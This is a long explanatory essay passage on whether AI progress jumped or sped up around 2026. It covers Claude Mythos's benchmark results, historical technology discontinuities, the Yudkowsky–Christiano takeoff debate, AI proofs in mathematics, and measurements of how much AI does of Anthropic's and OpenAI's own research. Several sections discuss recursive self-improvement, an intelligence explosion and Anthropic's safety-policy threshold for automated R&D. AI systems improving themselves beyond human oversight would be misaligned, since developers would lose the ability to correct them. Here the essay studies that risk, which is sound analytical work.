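Outside estimates, which convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale to allow comparison with other companies' models, put Mythos roughly on the existing trend. So Mythos stood out much more against earlier Claude models than against the best models from all companies, which fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had been behind and caught up. Todd also notes that the two indices may contain different tests, and guesses that Anthropic's includes more programming and long tasks for agents. A model could be ahead of the trend on those tasks and still be on trend overall.

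The size of Mythos is another likely cause. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, was back on the old trend. If a new method had suddenly made Anthropic's models better, Opus 4.7 should probably have benefited too. Making an unusually large model brings forward progress, but a company can't repeat that step every two months. Todd considers size and a chance result the most plausible explanations. He doubts that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to be the main cause.

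When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The test therefore could not confirm the horizon of about 40 hours that Todd had predicted from the index, and its longest task took only 30 hours. Estimates were already uncertain for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model's 12-hour estimate. In January, Ajeya Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original forecast but not directly comparable with it, because METR had used harder tasks.

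The case for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that the number of serious software flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the Mythos model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new classes of flaw. The number of recorded flaws also depends on how many people are looking for them, so the rise reflects the rush to use the model as well as its ability.

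Outsiders also see only the versions of a model that companies choose to show them. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos it first tested and the final one. Some of the apparent jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos therefore happened in smaller steps inside Anthropic.

Progress may have sped up as well as jumped. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three measures, but they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on answers that software checks. METR published later scores on Anthropic's index as part of an assessment that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises as a rough doubling in the pace of progress. These scores do not fit a single jump followed by the old trend. A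 jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits them quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), but this is one person's fit to a few points, and a somewhat smaller jump with a steeper slope afterwards might fit just as well.

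## Past jumps in technology, evolution and mathematics

A handful of Claude models is a short record for judging whether a technology has departed from its trend, but other technologies have much longer records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) counts how often past technologies jumped ahead of their trends, to help estimate how likely AI is to do the same.

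### How often technologies jump

The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and picked a measure that each might have changed, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They measured jumps in years of earlier progress, as with chess ratings, and usually extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers counted a jump as large if it was at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly departed from it.

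AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found ten events that caused a large, robust jump in at least one of them. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

These figures depend heavily on the measure and on the assumed trend. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Reaching that strength would have taken 3 million years on a linear trend, but only some 5,600 years on an exponential one (about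 eleven more doublings at 500 years each), which is roughly in line with the published figure.

If ships grow exponentially, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its trend. But the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size by the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. In fact, the Great Eastern never filled its holds, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

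Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this 32% is a loose upper limit for similar technologies. On average, a trend had such a jump about once in a thousand years. That would give any one measure a 1% chance per decade, although the average includes many centuries of slow change and poor records. Large, robust jumps still accounted for 14% of all the progress in these trends, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought. Fifteen of the trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

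Jumps were most common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These 16 measures averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting smaller and less certain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect fewer jumps in the things people care about most. If everyone can see that an improvement would be very valuable, companies will spend heavily to reach it early, and the cost will offset much of the gain. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation because they were vastly more powerful for their weight than ordinary explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same effect.

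AI Impacts therefore thought a jump around AGI unlikely unless AI differs from other technologies in some relevant way. It reviewed eleven proposed differences and found none convincing, though it left the question open. One was that a company could copy the first AGI onto a huge number of machines at once, but this is true of all software. A new audio player spreads without causing a jump because it replaces players that were only slightly worse, and the first AGI might likewise replace systems that were nearly as good. AI Impacts would consider jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI had made a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.

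### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's main counterexample comes from evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to people each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little about the animals' place in the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. If a modest change in brains could do that, a modest change in an AI system might too. The second step took about seven million years, which is short by evolutionary standards. On a scale where the 500 million years since the Cambrian period match the history of AI research since 1955, seven million years is about one year, though Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced.

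Paul Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technology. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at designing tools or doing science, so evolution could leave an easy improvement unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump, although the products have not changed. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for ways to make their systems more useful, so they should find the easy improvements early and progress should be smoother.

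Another reply is that people owe their power more to culture than to individual cleverness. AI Impacts suggests that language, which lets a group share what its members discover, may explain more of the difference than better brains do. Culture also accumulated slowly. People with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. The biological change that made technology possible had little visible effect for the first 200,000 years.

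Yudkowsky answered these points in an online debate with Christiano in September 2021. He accepted that AI developers, unlike evolution, would be aiming for general ability, so the path might look different. But he thought the human case was more impressive because evolution had not selected for science. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear power plants, with no new parts. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must open up many subjects at once, and that AI researchers could come across one.

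He also denied that a system with most of the parts must have much of the effect. Chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain, but they can't drive cars even at ten times the human accident rate. Nor did any company a few years before Amazon have 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its value. Ten thousand years of culture is also brief on an evolutionary timescale. If seven million years were compressed into one year, even 300,000 years would last only about two weeks.

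Christiano argued that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get a weak version of it as early as they can. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* suggests that simple, powerful changes probably existed, and that the disagreement is over whether people building AI would overlook them as evolution did. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year have a reason to look for such changes and evolution did not, which weakens the analogy a good deal, but companies can only search for changes they have thought of. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's reply, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

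The two men also argued over AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky saw a break in the trend. Christiano thought it represented a few years of progress at most, and that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes up a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. He did not expect one with AGI, because by then the whole industry would be spending enormous sums. He also made the testable prediction that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that it would go quickly from much worse than people to much better.

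### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

Mathematics is a good subject for such a test because its problems range from children's arithmetic to questions no one had been able to answer, and a proof is either valid or not. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, lists the steps. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025, they reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. In early 2026, they began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although nobody had seriously tried some of these.

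In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that *n* points on a flat surface can form only slightly more than *n* pairs exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements with far more. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, said that if a person had submitted the paper to a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a description of the result as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield.

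In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Patel says this took 88 hours. On October 6, the company released hundreds of results at once, 377 according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) and 706 according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction (reported in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

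Another of the October results was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The interesting ones lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the full hypothesis is that they all lie exactly on the line at 1/2. The weaker "quasi-Riemann" version is only that they all lie at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this version. The proof connected well-known ideas in a surprising way and introduced no new concepts.

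A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted every step.

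Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems, also rose steeply. When the top level, Tier 4, was introduced in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are only roughly comparable because of the revision. Taken at face value, they show a rise of 6.6 in log-odds in fourteen months, twice the rise on freelance projects over a similar period. At that pace, a model's chance of solving a given problem goes from 20% to 80% in six months.

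### Jump or threshold

Steady progress can produce a jump when a technology must cross a threshold before it can be used for a task. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that aeroplanes had not suddenly become fast. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, from 1903, could already fly at about the speed that liners would average in 1909, but it could not fly far enough. Speed and range both improved year by year, and once the range reached about 1,600 miles, aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic and the record reflected sixteen years of gains in speed at once.

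New mathematics has a similar threshold, because a proof counts as a discovery only if nobody has found it before. A system that improves from a schoolchild's level to a professor's discovers nothing along the way, since people have already solved every problem it can solve. Once it passes the best human efforts, it may solve hundreds of open problems in a few months. Companies also make progress look more sudden when they publish many results at once. OpenAI presumably did not find all its October results on October 6, and releasing them one by one would have caused less of a shock.

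The Riemann proof also had visible forerunners. The unit distance result came six months earlier, Navier–Stokes two months earlier and the quasi-Riemann result 45 days earlier. The proof also took sustained work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

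A rough calculation suggests that AI still advanced faster in mathematics than in other kinds of work. Olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem. If experts had spent 100 years of full-time work on Navier–Stokes, or 200,000 hours, that would be about 130,000 times as long, or 17 doublings. At the pace of METR's time horizons, one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would have taken five years to get from Olympiad problems to Navier–Stokes, but it took fourteen months. If the true figure was 1,000 years of work, AI would have taken six years at that pace. Hours of human effort may be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI, especially if the solution combines ideas from fields that few people know equally well.

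On this reckoning, AI reached Navier–Stokes about four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate jump, which has to be at least ten years ahead. But a standard measured in years suits technologies that change slowly. When ability doubles every 3.6 months, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, an improvement of about ten billion times. AI could transform mathematics and much else without ever making a jump of that size.

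Forecasters were surprised in any case. According to Williams, after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, expert forecasters put a 10% chance on anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and prediction markets gave low odds for the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Earlier in the year, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* had described AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. These misses do not prove that progress broke from its trend, because forecasters can fail to extrapolate a steady trend. Tao had also said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and AI systems turned out to be good at finding connections.

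Christiano's prediction did badly here. Chess programs took ten to fifteen years to go from losing most games against a grandmaster to winning most of them, but AI took only about two years to go from failing school mathematics competitions to solving problems no one had solved. Christiano's more general claim did better, since every famous result had a slightly less impressive forerunner. Yudkowsky had granted in 2021 that people would always be able to find forerunners afterwards, but doubted that they would come early enough to matter. In mathematics they came weeks or months ahead, which gave mathematicians time to notice but hardly gave a student time to choose a different career.

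### Whether mathematics previews AI research

People had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, and Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams considers it equally possible that the ability to prove such results does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

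Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argues that the ability extends at least to AI research, and the speed of progress in mathematics is a large part of why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI systems succeed in mathematics because they are enormously persistent and unusually good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that the same qualities help in AI research. He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had already found that attention helped a network handle long sequences, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have combined the existing ideas into a transformer two years earlier.

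Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, which dates from August 2026, before the famous results of that autumn, describes mathematics as a series of activities that machines have taken over one after another. Calculation filled perhaps half the working lives of eminent mathematicians until computers took it over in the twentieth century. Over the past forty years, software has come to do most of the routine manipulation of formulas, and now AI is taking over proof. Ord thinks that leaves two deeper activities, asking good questions and opening new fields.

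Choosing good questions matters in mathematics because there are so many bad ones. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could settle each in a microsecond would still not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out, unless it had some guidance on where to look. A good question also contains most of the information in its answer. For example, "Are there infinitely many primes?" needs only a "yes" to become a theorem. New fields of mathematics are even rarer than good questions. Ord observed that someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet two thousand years passed before anyone thought of them. He found very little evidence that AI could pose good questions or found new fields, though he allowed that it might learn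 to very soon.

Patel accepts the observation but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He adds that the missing abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a list of settled conjectures is of little use to them unless it leads to new ideas. AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models better, and they have made fifteen years of progress without much new theory. Solving a long list of small, well-defined problems would be extremely valuable to them.

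This is persuasive for work such as making code run faster, where the aim is fixed and a number shows whether a change helped. It is less persuasive for deciding what to work on. The number of possible changes to a training method is as unmanageable as the number of possible theorems, and in the tests by Epoch AI and METR, models reused existing ideas and designed evaluations that nobody wanted. Mistakes also cost more than in mathematics. A proof checker can reject a bad proof almost for free, but an AI company often has to train a model to find out that an idea is bad. If one idea in a thousand works and each test costs $1,000, a company can find a good idea by persistence alone for about $1 million, which any leading company would gladly pay. If each test requires a $10 million training run, the same search costs $10 billion, and the company needs a person or machine that can tell beforehand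 which ideas are worth trying.

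## Records from AI companies and from the wider economy

Two AI companies have published figures for how much of their own research AI already does. Automating AI research matters more than automating the work of, say, a law firm, because it could drive the self-improvement loop. Some observers see the trend as a step towards full automation and others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop at Georgetown University.

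### The share of research that AI does

Anthropic sorts its research and development by whether people or its AI model, Claude, lead the work. Claude led under 1% of it in February 2026. In August it led more than 26%, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: the share of work Claude leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

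Two data points are consistent with very different forecasts. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, Claude will lead half of the work by February 2027 and all of it by early 2028. If the share follows an S-curve, as people's results against chess programs did, it passed half in October 2026 and will reach 95% by March 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

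The share also doesn't measure how important the work is. In November, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Claude's 26% therefore probably consists disproportionately of less critical work.

OpenAI has a narrower measure, the share of research tasks its agents complete unaided. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At that pace, a rise of about 1.05 in log-odds over seven months, success would go from 20% to 80% in about a year and a half. METR's time horizons imply that the same rise takes one and a half to two and a half years for tasks of a fixed length, so the two records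 agree fairly well, although METR's comes from a test and OpenAI's from daily work.

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The average also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. It rises if researchers learn which tasks suit the agents, even if the agents stay the same, and it can stay flat while the agents improve if researchers assign harder tasks.

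Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude's performance on particular parts of research. The company gives each new model the same test, which is to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

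A second experiment left more to the agents. They formed hypotheses, tested them and shared the results with one another to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

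Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whose suggestion was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time five months later. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean a model has better judgement than a researcher. The models' scores can still be compared with each other, because all the models faced the same moments.

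### Why more code need not mean faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines for the same job, and engineers now write things that nobody would have bothered with before. Some of this extra work may hardly affect research, but some is valuable. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years.

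AI that writes useful code speeds up only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The project then takes 56% as long as before, so research is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, research would be only twice as fast, because the other half of the project would take as long as before. Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In response, the company has Claude check every change first. It estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

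Asking researchers how much faster they work has other problems. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the estimate implies Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

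An earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, fared worse under outside review. METR (2026) found that it gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". People are also bad at judging their own speed. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Both the tools and their users have improved since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust the poll.

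OpenAI's spending may be harder to dismiss. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. List prices overstate what the computing power costs OpenAI, but it could have used that power for experiments or customers, so people there presumably think the agents are worth a lot.

Anthropic argues that AI research would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People would do only the few percent of the work that sets the direction. This argument supports a large but limited speed-up. If setting the direction is 5% of the work and everything else becomes instant, research becomes 20 times as fast and then stops accelerating, unless AI also helps people choose directions faster.

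### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Results are a better measure of the speed of research than the amount of code or the researchers' impressions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

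They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

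The statistics also depend on which models they include. Mowshowitz points out that ruling out a single step at Mythos Preview requires the scores of unreleased models, which outsiders don't normally see.

Readers cannot check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

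METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this gives METR an obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration, and Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's.

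In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company allowed that the factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. In an amended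 filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out in three steps how much faster researchers would have to be to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

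1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training computation. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth and computation still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast to double the total. If they used to supply two thirds, the factor is 2.5.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed has to rise by the square of the factor. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3, which makes researchers 4 to 9 times as fast.
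3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra puts it at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up with internal models. Cotra finds the match surprisingly close, though self-reports are weak evidence for such a chain of assumptions.

The second step assumes that computing power for experiments did not also grow faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. A company whose researchers suddenly produce four times as many ideas has good reason to test four times as many. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

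L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI quadruples L while C stays the same, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If C quadruples too, progress is 4 times as fast, and AI labour accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. This split attributes 44% of METR's 80% figure to AI labour and 36% to computing power, with the two shares adding up to the 80%. METR's statement about training computation doesn't contradict this, because experiments draw on a separate budget.

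The split assumes that extra computing power costs the same however much a company uses. But Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company would have added less, and AI deserves more of the credit. One could also credit AI with the whole 80%, since the extra experiments were worth running only because AI supplied the ideas.

Tadepalli's correction changes how much faster researchers must be to explain the acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast without more computing power for experiments takes researchers who are 5 to 7 times as fast. If computing power grew in step with researchers' speed, researchers who are 2.5 to 3 times as fast would be enough, which fits better with the doubts about the staff poll. The correction also implies that the self-improvement loop depends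 more on new chips and data centres, which take years to build. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

### Whether an explosion is visible

Technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that no intelligence explosion was visible. He had found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based estimates of task length and OpenAI's internal data. OpenAI's November figure also suggests a gap. OpenAI's agents completed a little under half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, while the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's test.

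This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work today. It is weaker evidence about the rate of change. If the length of tasks that AI can do at work doubles every 3.6 months, as on METR's test, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half, and an explosion would still reach real work after that delay.

METR's finding, two months later, also leaves the question open, because progress can speed up once without exploding. Progress may have jumped to 1.9 times its old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, or it may have climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times over the year, which gives the same average. In the following year, Anthropic would make 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace in the first case, and 3.7 years' worth in the second if the climb continued in a straight line. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence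 within a year. The growth equation gives almost identical curves in the early months whether or not progress will explode, so the public data cannot confirm or rule out an explosion. The data do count against forecasts that AI would make little difference so soon, such as Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel answers objections to his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. One came from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of superintelligence approaching. Patel largely agrees about the present. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he expects narrow skill at AI research to produce broad ability later, by fitting into one year as much progress as separated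 GPT-3 from GPT-6. If he is right, ordinary workplaces would be among the last places to show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can only improve a score once someone has defined it, and that turning a vague goal into a score AI cannot game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, how quickly AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods tend to generalise beyond the score they were built for. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for text and images of all kinds.

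Wu also objected that Patel avoids the hard problem by assuming AI will automate the work on data. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If these findings are right, AI that can do AI research could improve data too.

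These replies work best for the early stages of training, where loss is easy to compute and fairly reliable. They work less well for judgement, because nobody has a comparable measure of whether a research plan is wise or a report picks out the right findings. A self-improvement loop could therefore speed up progress on everything Patel lists while AI kept making the mistakes that Epoch AI found in its own office.

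### Invention, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a delay between advances in AI research and their effects on the economy, even if research speeds up. They separate three steps that are often grouped together as "AI progress". Researchers invent methods and make models more capable. Developers turn these into products reliable enough for a particular use. People and organisations then adopt the products and change their habits, rules and staffing to suit them. Each step has its own pace, and the last depends on how fast institutions can change.

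A capable system can fail at the second step, as one did in medicine. The American health software company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's tests, but in use it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Where mistakes can kill people, buyers want evidence and regulators want more of it, and producing it takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

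These records also show the difference between trying a product and relying on it. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Programming is the strongest evidence against a uniformly slow pace. Anthropic launched Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. By mid-2026, according to The Next Web, the agent was making 2.6 million changes a week, 4.5% of the total, to public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Programmers can adopt a tool in an afternoon, and they can usually undo its mistakes. Their work already exists as text, and they can find many faults quickly by running the program. Hospitals have few of these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for such differences, but the differences make an economy-wide average a poor guide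 to any one occupation.

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks adoption by matching conversations with Claude to the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. In the first report, from February 2025, Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. By January 2026, the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks had reached 49%. This fits well with the incremental picture, in which AI reaches a few tasks in many jobs long before it reaches most tasks in any one job. But the 49% figure combines data from several reports, and a combined count of tasks can only rise as reports are added.

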